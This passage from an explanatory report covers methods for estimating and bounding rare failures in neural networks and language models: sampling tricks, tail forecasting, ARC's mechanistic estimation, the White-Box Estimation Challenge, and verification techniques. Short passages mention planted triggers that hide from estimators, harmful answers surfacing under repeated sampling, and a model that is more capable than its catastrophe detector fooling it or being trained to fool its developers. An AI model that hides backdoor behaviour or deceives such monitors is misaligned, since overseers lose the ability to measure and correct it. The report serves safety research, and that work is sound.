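Even the "true" probabilities are rough estimates for the rarest tokens. For a token with probability $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion runs contain only about four hits, which gives a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens with fewer than 20 hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently under equal penalties.

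The shape of the fitted tail is a bigger worry. In a test with 12 target tokens on hexadecimal strings, one GA-AMLS estimate was at least 1,000 times too low. When a normal distribution replaced the heavier-tailed one, 11 of the 12 estimates were too low by at least that factor. Few ordinary activations lie far enough into the tail to help show which distribution is right. The sampler can also reach activations that no real input produces.

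### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

People worry about failures in whole answers, not single tokens. Because chatbots' answers are partly random, the same prompt can get thousands of safe answers and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five chat models. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

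To estimate such probabilities with less sampling, they build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it, as in the toy example. The resulting estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$.

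Some of their estimates go much lower. For the model Phi-4, the estimate was $5\times10^{-12}$ for one offensive request and $1.5\times10^{-3}$ for a paraphrase of that request. Further sampling supported the high estimates for paraphrases, but 10,000 samples can't confirm a figure like $5\times10^{-12}$.

Splitting also works on unfinished answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model at intervals and group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end badly. They continue more copies from the groups that seem most likely to end badly and fewer from the rest, adjusting the weights to match. If two of 100 partial answers seem likely to end badly, 50 copies might share their combined weight of 2%, so each copy counts as 0.04%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however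 the groups are formed, though uninformative groups make it less precise.

As the researchers built them, both methods need access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers, and tests it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method uses splitting to estimate how often prompts provoke extremely long answers, with as few as 200 runs. Length is convenient to measure because it shows how close an answer is to the limit. But the prompts are made by converting random numbers to text with a separate model's vocabulary, so Eshra and colleagues offer the probabilities for comparing models, not as rates in real use.

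### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, can extend an estimate beyond the prompts anyone has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test set:

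$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\psi+b,$$

where $1/n$ is the share of prompts with at least that score. Extending the line predicts the riskiest prompt in a larger set.

Suppose the line puts the riskiest of 100 prompts at $p=10^{-8}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 at $10^{-4}$. Each tenfold increase in prompts halves $-\ln p$, which is the same as taking the square root of $p$. The line therefore predicts 1% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 10% for the riskiest of 100,000. Sampling one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would probably show no failures.

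Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts asking about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. Overall, their forecasts reached up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. The average error for the riskiest prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders, or a factor of 250, for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. The forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

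Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence as a stand-in for a harmful answer, because it takes only one run of the model to compute. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but those failures were common enough to measure with a few hundred samples per prompt. In every test, the larger set came from the same source as the smaller one. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their prompts or attackers adapt to the model.

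### When nothing rises towards failure

All these methods need either a signal that changes as inputs get closer to failure or a tail with a regular shape. Suppose the toy model gave no partial credit and treated 777776 exactly like 123456. Gradients would then not favour 7, so importance sampling would almost certainly return zero. Splitting would never get past the first step, because every input except 777777 would have the same score. A forecast would extrapolate from ten prompts unrelated to the failure. QLD might work, but only if each half of the input still had its own effect on the activations. A planted trigger can be isolated in the same way, and an estimate of zero could mean either that the model is safe or that the search has failed.

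So these methods provide estimates, whereas a clean random sample gives a bound that holds for any network. Researchers have checked the estimates where they could determine the true probabilities, down to about $10^{-9}$ for single tokens in tiny models and about $10^{-4}$ for whole answers from larger ones. Using the methods on rarer failures assumes that the errors stay similar. Parulekar and Liu therefore treat their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as guarantees.

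Importance sampling can give a lower bound on the failure probability. As with the randomised counting of failures described earlier, one twentieth of the estimate is a valid lower bound with 95% confidence. This can show that a model is dangerous, but there is no matching upper bound to show that it is safe.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation, even though it did worse in their comparison, because it doesn't have to find a failure first. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the hash as random gives a probability of $2^{-256}$.

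## Can estimates read from the weights match sampling?

Activation extrapolation still runs the model on samples to fit a distribution. ARC now wants to calculate that distribution from the weights alone. Such a mechanistic estimate assumes typical behaviour instead of the worst case, so it gives no guaranteed bound.

ARC's 2025 essay *Competing with sampling* sets the standard that a mechanistic estimate, one read from the weights, should be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

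### The matching sampling principle

Suppose an engineer wants the average output of a network $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, over random inputs $x$. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this average is the failure probability. After $n$ random runs, the sample average has an expected squared error of $\mathrm{Var}_x[f_\theta(x)]/n$.

Under the first version of ARC's matching sampling principle, every network design has an estimator $G$ that can do equally well with the right help. For any weights there is an explanation $\pi$, no longer than a fixed multiple of the list of weights, such that for every $n$:

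- $G$ takes at most a fixed multiple of the time that $n$ runs of the network would take.
- Its error satisfies
$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,n)-\mathbb{E}_x[f_\theta(x)]\big)^2\le\frac{\mathrm{Var}_x[f_\theta(x)]}{n}.$$
- $G$ is mechanistic.

The explanation is meant for the estimator, not for people. ARC expects that it will be written in a formal language and may be as large as the network and just as hard to read.

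This version has a loophole. Nothing stops $\pi$ from simply containing the average, which $G$ could then copy out. ARC's repair is to split the input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, and to ask for the average over $x$ in a randomly chosen context:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,n)-\mathbb{E}_x[f_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[f_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

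Here $c$ is like a system prompt and $x$ is like the user's message. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone picks $c$. With 100 bits of context there are about $10^{30}$ different averages, far too many to list in $\pi$, so the explanation has to describe something about how the network works.

The third condition, that $G$ be mechanistic, has no formal definition. This is a problem because ordinary sampling already meets the time condition and, on average, the error condition. Roughly, ARC means that the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure and never assume that inputs it hasn't run resemble those it has. Suppose a simple analysis of a network with 100-bit inputs suggests an average of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator that can't explain why the outputs are 1 has to return $100/2^{100}$,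 because the tests correct the simple analysis on only those 100 inputs. It may run randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

An estimator that only matched sampling would not help with rare failures. If the failure probability is one in a billion and the budget is a million runs, the error condition allows an error of about 32 in a billion, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network, including the least structured ones, will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure it can exploit.

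### Two ways to use structure

In ARC's first example, a program called a catastrophe detector reads a model's output and raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million. If an explanation shows that they are independent, the probability of an alarm is

$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}.$$

Sampling alarms directly would take around $10^{18}$ runs, while ARC estimates that sampling the three conditions separately would take about three million. That is a bare minimum, since each condition has a 37% chance of never occurring in a million runs, which would make the product zero. A hundred million runs per condition would typically estimate each factor to within about 10%, and would still take billions of times fewer runs than direct sampling. As with QLD, the estimate's accuracy depends on the independence assumption. If the three conditions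 always occurred together, the estimate would be a trillion times too low.

The second example uses exhaustive enumeration. A function takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple analysis suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is about 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with around 10,000 runs. Now suppose an explanation shows that only the first ten bits affect the output. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations of those bits, so the estimator can run them all and get the exact answer. The explanation only reduces the number of cases to check from about $10^{30}$ to 1,024. It doesn't have to include the 49% figure, which has no deeper cause.

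If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator runs 512 different cases and assumes that half of the remaining outputs are ones. If the 1,024 outputs behave like coin flips, its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. The advantage is small because this function has no structure left to exploit once the other 90 bits are removed. ARC expects many problems to have a range of budgets where the advantage is this small, which is why the principle is only that estimates can match sampling.

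### Propagating a distribution through the layers

ARC's main method for random networks is cumulant propagation. It starts from a description of the input distribution, then approximates the distribution of the network's internal values one layer at a time.

Cumulants are the numbers in that description. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, where a covariance measures how two values vary together. For a bell curve, all higher-order cumulants are zero. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, and higher orders measure subtler departures from a bell curve.

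Multiplying by a weight matrix is easy to handle, because a mean vector $\mu$ becomes $W\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. ReLUs are harder. If a ReLU's input follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output is

$$\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of a point. But the output is no longer a bell curve, so the next layer's input is only approximately one.

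The tiny network from the discussion of verifiers, with one more layer, shows what each order adds. The input $x$ follows a standard bell curve, and the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-1\big)$.

| What the estimate tracks | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Means and variances, treating the two inner ReLUs as independent | 0.238 |
| Their covariance as well | 0.153 |
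| The third cumulant of their sum as well | 0.165 |
| True value | 0.167 |

The first estimate is 43% too high because only one of the inner ReLUs can be active at a time. Including the covariance accounts for this. The remaining error arises mainly because the sum of the two ReLUs has a skewed distribution, and including the third cumulant corrects most of that error.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the order of the cumulants. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, about 33,000 variances and covariances, 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones. The method therefore works best when the low orders carry nearly all the information, as they do in a wide network with random weights. Each neuron in such a network adds up many weakly related values, so the distribution of the sum is close to a bell curve.

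### Results on wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested an improved version in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the simplest kind of network, in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies a function such as ReLU. The MLPs they tested had random, untrained weights, and their inputs were random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve.

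For a network of width $w$ and fixed depth, reaching a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ takes sampling time proportional to $w^2/\varepsilon^2$. The best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to

$$\frac{w}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which is faster by a factor of the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLUs, and requires a fairly small error, with $\varepsilon^2$ at most about $1/w^2$. The theorem also hides constants that grow with depth.

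The researchers therefore measured ReLU networks of width 256, using 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. The best estimates were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. In some cases they used less than a hundredth of sampling's compute for the same error. With eight layers, the estimates began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the current code often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it.

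Wu and colleagues tested the method on rare outputs by replacing the last ReLU with a step that outputs 1 only if its input exceeds 3. They gave it about as much compute as 5,695 samples would take. For probabilities around two in a million, its typical error was under 30%, while a random sample of that size would contain no 1s about 99% of the time. The method still beat the alternatives at probabilities nearly 100 times lower.

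A sampling bound holds for any fixed network, and its uncertainty comes from the random inputs. The theorem about cumulant propagation instead bounds the squared error averaged over random choices of the weights. If that average is $\varepsilon^2$, at most 1% of random networks can have an error above $10\varepsilon$, but the theorem doesn't limit the error on a trained network or on one designed to mislead the estimator.

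### A contest on deeper networks

To improve the method for deeper networks, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each final neuron. The program may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

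In the first phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the compute budget was equal to about 65,000 runs. One entry, described in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), ran each network on a fixed set of evenly spread points instead of random ones. Its squared error was about 2.7 times lower than that of plain sampling, and its contest score, which also rewards unused compute, was 4.2 times better.

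Another participant, jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the published entries with a language model's help. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* describes an improved form of cumulant propagation that cut the squared error by 77% compared with the third-order version but was still 7.94 times worse than evenly spread sampling on the same networks. jamesrahenry also compared a simple propagation method with plain sampling at small budgets and found that they performed about equally at width 256 and depth 32. The depth at which sampling matched propagation rose with width, from under 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024.

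These results fit ARC's theory, which predicts an advantage only when a network is wide enough for its depth. They also show that plain random sampling is a fairly weak baseline. For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. Submissions for that phase closed on 17 October 2026. The prizes depend on a final run on unseen networks, so scores from the public rounds are provisional.

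*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a second-phase entry whose estimate is three-quarters covariance propagation and one-quarter sampling, and is more accurate than either alone. This is expected if the two methods make unrelated errors. For example, if covariance propagation has a third of sampling's squared error, the blend's squared error is 25% lower than covariance propagation's. An engineer who only wants an accurate number may have no reason to choose between the methods. ARC also wants to learn how to deduce behaviour from weights, so its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) set aside separate prizes for mechanistic ideas.

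### Small trained networks

Training is a harder problem than depth because it can make a few high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only the low orders will miss them. There are too many high-order cumulants to track them all, so the method would need a way to identify the important ones.

The problem barely arises in networks with a single hidden layer. If the network's inputs follow a bell curve, so do the inputs to its ReLUs, whatever the weights are. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) gives exact formulas for the mean and variance of the output of such trained networks. Even tiny networks can be difficult when they have more than one hidden layer.

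ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the longest studying the ones that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling |
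| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

The smallest network only has to find the smaller of two numbers. One can draw each pair as a point in a plane, which the network's ReLUs divide into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the network's two output scores is a simple linear formula. In four of the wedges, the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients show that the network is always right. The line where the two numbers are equal runs through the other two. There the network puts almost the same weight on both numbers, but they differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, so its boundary is slightly tilted. The share of points between the two lines is about

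$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times2^{11}}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

which is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

Checking every wedge is another form of enumeration, and the number of wedges grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC kept the work manageable by using approximate symmetries to treat similar wedges together.

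ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function in the 432-parameter network. One of the 16 hidden neurons approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest one. Others compute the largest number with some other position excluded, which helps to identify the second largest. ARC used these findings to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy with 22 hidden neurons. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not interpret, and the small errors in the approximate descriptions add up. Sampling takes a fraction of a second to do 10,000 runs, which give the accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points.

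ARC has posed matching sampling on this network as an open challenge and says a solution would be a major research breakthrough. In a later post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that ARC still doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem involving this kind of structure, and that continued failure on toy examples would be a huge red flag.

### Finding the explanation

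Even if every network has a suitable explanation, it is useful only if someone can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, "train and explain", in which an algorithm updates the explanation as the weights change during training. This algorithm would take about as long as the training itself. The total computation would roughly double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

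ARC has another reason to watch training. If strong program scrambling is possible, as most cryptographers believe, someone could scramble a finished network so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its weights would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. Recording the network's structure as it forms might avoid this problem, but an outside auditor who received only the finished weights could not do that.

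Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, separates the plan into two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has an explanation. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, thinks this is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly all the surprises they have studied. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Christiano gives this less than a 50% chance, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach fails, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance of knowing within six to twelve months.

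David Matolcsi was sceptical of ARC's agenda after working there for a little over a year. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), a series of posts that ARC recommends, explains why. Matolcsi recalls being unable to answer basic questions from outsiders, such as what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, or what kind of object the argument would be. ARC later adopted the matching sampling principle, which partly answers the first question. Under this principle, an explanation is good enough if it lets the estimator do at least as well as sampling. The second question is still largely open, though ARC's best guess is that explanations will be compressed descriptions of the weights.

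Analysing a model's weights cannot establish how often people ask for help with homework, so somebody has to sample real conversations. ARC argues that sampling is safe for this purpose because nothing has optimised the world the way training has optimised the model, to look good and possibly to fool its developers. One could therefore learn the input distribution from samples and analyse only the model mechanistically. This argument is less convincing when some of the inputs come from attackers, who choose them to cause failures. ARC has so far spent very little time on this part of the plan.

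### Recognising a catastrophe

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe also requires a detector that recognises one. Like the graders in sampling tests, the detector can miss cases, and the estimate leaves these out. A model more capable than the detector might fool it.

ARC's proposed answer is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means explaining why the detector normally stays silent in training and then flagging any input on which it stays silent for a different reason. Developers would train the model to avoid both alarms and flags. But in *A Mike's-Eye View*, an ARC researcher admits to being unable to describe how this would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and it is mostly on hold while ARC works on the estimates themselves.

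## When can a few checks stand for all inputs?

A mechanistic estimate avoids checking every input, but its result is not certain. Several older results achieve certainty or near-certainty with a limited number of checks by assuming something about the function's structure. The cubic proof for the largest-of-four networks used such an assumption to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, and that assumption holds for every network of that design. Other assumptions are harder to establish for a trained network.

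### Outputs that change slowly

A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $r$ never changes the output by more than $Lr$. An engineer who knows $L$ can check a grid of points and bound the outputs between them. Suppose each coordinate of a network's input lies between 0 and 1, and $L=2$ when distance means the largest change in any coordinate. If the grid contains every combination of ten values per coordinate (0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95), no input is more than 0.05 from a checked point, so every output is within 0.1 of a checked output. If every checked output meets the specification's limit with more than 0.1 to spare, the specification holds for every input. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) proves a result of this kind for regions around a given input.

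A grid with ten points per input requires $10^5$ checks for a network with five inputs, which takes a tenth of a second at a million runs a second. A 28-by-28 image has 784 inputs, so the same grid requires $10^{784}$ checks. *ModelGuard* (2021), which describes a tool for checking models against data, rejects the plain grid for this reason.

Random points can replace the grid, but more of them are needed. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) divides the input space into cells and bounds the chance that some cell gets no test. If there are $10^5$ equally likely cells, about 1.5 million random tests reach all of them with 95% confidence. In one of the paper's examples, the simulated system's behaviour changes abruptly at a wall, so no Lipschitz constant exists there and the certificate doesn't apply.

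Every ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant, but computing the smallest valid one is NP-hard, as *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes. Multiplying the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a distance gives an upper bound that is easy to compute. For ten layers that can each stretch distances threefold, the bound is $3^{10}=59{,}049$. The smallest valid constant may be far lower, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most.

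Designers can avoid the problem by restricting every layer so that it never stretches distances, which gives $L=1$ for the whole network. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to models with billions of parameters. A single run of such a network certifies a whole ball of inputs. If the top score leads the next by $m$, no input change smaller than $m/2$ can alter the label, because no score can change by more than the distance moved. This proves a local property without a verifier, but covering the whole input space would still take an enormous number of balls.

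### Polynomials of low degree

A polynomial can't be zero almost everywhere and non-zero on a few rare inputs. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma makes this precise. Take a non-zero polynomial $P$ of total degree $d$, meaning that the exponents in any one term add up to at most $d$, and draw each variable at random from a set $S$ of values. Then

$$\Pr\big[P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=0\big]\le\frac{d}{|S|}.$$

For degree 100 and a set of a billion values, this is one in ten million, however many variables there are.

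To test whether two such polynomials are identical, an engineer evaluates both at one random point. If they differ, their difference is a non-zero polynomial, so the probability that they agree at that point is at most one in ten million. Testing a second random point reduces this to one in 100 trillion. If the engineer didn't know that both functions were such polynomials, it would take 30 million random tests without a disagreement to bound the probability of disagreement at one in ten million, and the functions might still differ on some input.

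ReLU networks don't satisfy the premise, because no polynomial is zero for all negative inputs and non-zero for all positive ones, as a ReLU is. A ReLU network can therefore match its specification everywhere except in one tiny region. A network that squares its values instead of applying ReLUs is a polynomial, but each squaring layer doubles the degree. Ten layers give degree 1,024 and a bound of about one in a million. Thirty layers give a degree above a billion, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. The lemma also requires exact arithmetic and a specification that is itself a low-degree polynomial, which rules out tasks like recognising cats.

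Linearity testing, devised by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, also tests its own premise. Suppose a black box $f$ takes a string of bits and returns one bit. It is linear if

$$f(x)+f(y)=f(x+y)$$

for all $x$ and $y$, where each bit is added separately and $1+1=0$. The test picks $x$ and $y$ at random and checks this equation, which takes three runs. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that if $f$ differs from every linear function on at least a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, it fails the test with a probability of at least $2\delta/9$. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, improve this to $\delta$. So if $f$ passes 300 rounds, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that it agrees with some linear function on at least 99% of inputs. This is true even for 1,000-bit inputs, of which there are about $10^{301}$.

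The other 1% could still contain a trigger, but linearity also lets an engineer correct $f$. To get an answer for an input $x_0$, a program picks a random $x$ and computes $f(x_0+x)+f(x)$. Each of these two inputs is uniformly random on its own, so the result is right at least 98% of the time, whatever $x_0$ is. If the program takes the majority of eleven attempts, it is wrong less than once in 30 million. Planting a trigger at $x_0$ would not help an attacker, because the program almost never runs $f$ on $x_0$. The guarantee covers every input, but only for the corrected program, not for $f$.

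The test extends to other kinds of addition, including addition modulo 113, although enumeration is quick enough there to make the test unnecessary. Related tests check whether a function is close to a low-degree polynomial. Nobody knows of a similar equation that connects a language model's correct answer for one prompt with its answers for other, randomly chosen prompts.

### Machines with few states

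Some specifications cover inputs of every length, so the input space is infinite. A finite-state machine reads such an input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Chow and Vasilevskii's W-method tests whether a black box behaves exactly like a given machine. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe it as follows. Each test joins three parts:

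1. a beginning that takes the specified machine to one of its states
2. any sequence of up to $k+1$ symbols
3. an ending from a set that can tell any two states apart

If the black box has at most $k$ more states than the specification and matches it on every such test, then it matches the specification on every input of any length.

Their example is a four-state machine that accepts strings of the letters a and b whose second-to-last letter is a. The beginnings are the empty string, "a", "aa" and "ab", and the endings are the empty string and "a". If the black box has no more than four states, this gives 14 different test strings, none longer than four letters. Allowing for ten extra states raises the number to as many as 32,760. Each extra state roughly doubles the number of tests because the alphabet has two letters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each extra state would multiply the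 number by roughly 50,000.

Recurrent networks are the natural candidates for this method. They read one symbol at a time and carry a list of numbers forward as their memory. If the list has 100 numbers of 32 bits each, the network has at most $2^{3{,}200}$, or about $10^{963}$, states. This limit is valid but far too high to be useful.

Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, used a randomised version of the W-method, with no limit on the number of states, to test neural networks that had learned seven simple languages and classified every training and validation string correctly. A program built a finite-state machine to imitate each network, searched for a string on which the two disagreed, and enlarged the machine to fix the disagreement. In one run, the program soon arrived at the correct five-state machine for the language. After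 another 1,428 tests, it found a string that the network got wrong. Plain random testing took 33,929 tests to find such a string. Seven rounds later, the imitation had 431 states. Across the seven languages, the randomised W-method exposed errors in six of the networks.

Another experiment used strings of letters and balanced brackets. Random testing had produced an imitation of the network that, with 99% confidence, disagreed with it on at most 0.1% of random strings. The randomised W-method found a disagreement after about 166 tests on average. Both results can be right, because random strings rarely contain the nested brackets that caused the disagreements.

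The theorem does not apply to Muškardin's version, which tries only some of the middle sequences and has no valid limit on the number of states. Finding no disagreements would therefore not prove that the machine and the network are equivalent. In a competition example from Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig's *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (2023), an 18-state machine matched one network on all but 0.0002% of the competition's test strings, yet a stronger search found many more disagreements. For another network, they could not find any meaningful structure. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) checks each imitation against the specification as it goes, but it also relies on random samples to judge whether the imitation matches the network.

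### From one length to the next

Induction can also cover inputs of every length. When two numbers are added by hand, each column involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only $10\times10\times2=200$ cases. Suppose a recurrent network reads one column at a time, and after each column its memory holds exactly one of two values, one for each carry. If it starts with no carry and produces the correct digit and next carry in all 200 cases, it adds numbers of every length correctly.

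Trained networks rarely meet this premise, because their memory can drift slightly with each step until an answer changes. An engineer could enforce it by rounding the memory to one of the two values after each column, much as rounding sensor readings to a grid made it possible to enumerate the aircraft networks' inputs.

A transformer has no running memory of this kind, but it can write its answer one digit at a time. *Position Coupling* (2024) gives the weights of a one-layer transformer, chosen by hand, and proves that it adds correctly. The transformer writes the sum backwards, starting with the units. Each new digit depends only on its own column and the carry, which is easy to recover from the previous column. If that column's two digits minus its answer digit make 9 or 10, there was a carry, and if they make −1 or 0, there was none. So if each digit is right whenever the earlier ones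 are, the whole sum is right. A transformer that represents each token with $d$ numbers, where $d$ is at least 21, can add numbers of up to

$$2^{\lfloor(d-17)/2\rfloor}-2$$

digits. For $d=64$ that is 8,388,606 digits, while even the pairs of ten-digit numbers are too many to enumerate.

Such a proof can still hold when the transformer rounds its arithmetic. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) constructs a transformer that adds any two $n$-digit numbers at a fixed precision, although its width grows with $n^2$.

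Another option is to write an ordinary program and compile it into a transformer. *ALTA* (2024) does this with a program that adds numbers of any length, using $N+2$ layers for numbers of $N$ digits. The compiled network computed every sampled sum correctly, for numbers of 1 to 50 digits. A proof that the program is correct would cover every length, but it would apply to the network only if the compiler were also proved correct.

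None of these networks learned its weights from examples. *ALTA* reports that transformers trained on addition did poorly on numbers longer than those in training, unless the training included carefully designed supervision of the intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) comes closer to proving the premise for a trained network. It shows by induction over the training steps that the right weights grow while the others stay negligible. But the theorem applies to a particular transformer design and a synthetic task, so it doesn't cover a language model trained on ordinary text.

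### Noise around a single input

Randomized smoothing needs no premise about the network, because it builds slow change into the system around it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any image classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$. For each image, $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give when random noise changes every pixel. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the top label has a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, then $g$ gives the same label to every image within a distance of

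$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, that has a fraction $p$ of a bell curve's area to its left. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is $0.5\times2.33$, or about 1.16.

When an attacker moves the image, the cloud of noisy copies around it moves too. In the proof, the worst case is a classifier with a straight boundary at right angles to the move, with 99% of the original cloud on the correct side. That boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, so the attacker has to move the image by 1.16 before half the cloud is on the wrong side.

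Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 grey levels each. A distance of 1.16 spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical photograph changes each value by less than one grey level.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the engineer estimates it by sampling. If 688 noisy copies all get the expected label, $p$ is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. More copies increase the radius slowly, and even 100,000 unanimous copies would certify only about 1.9. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These were their results:

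| Radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy certified within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

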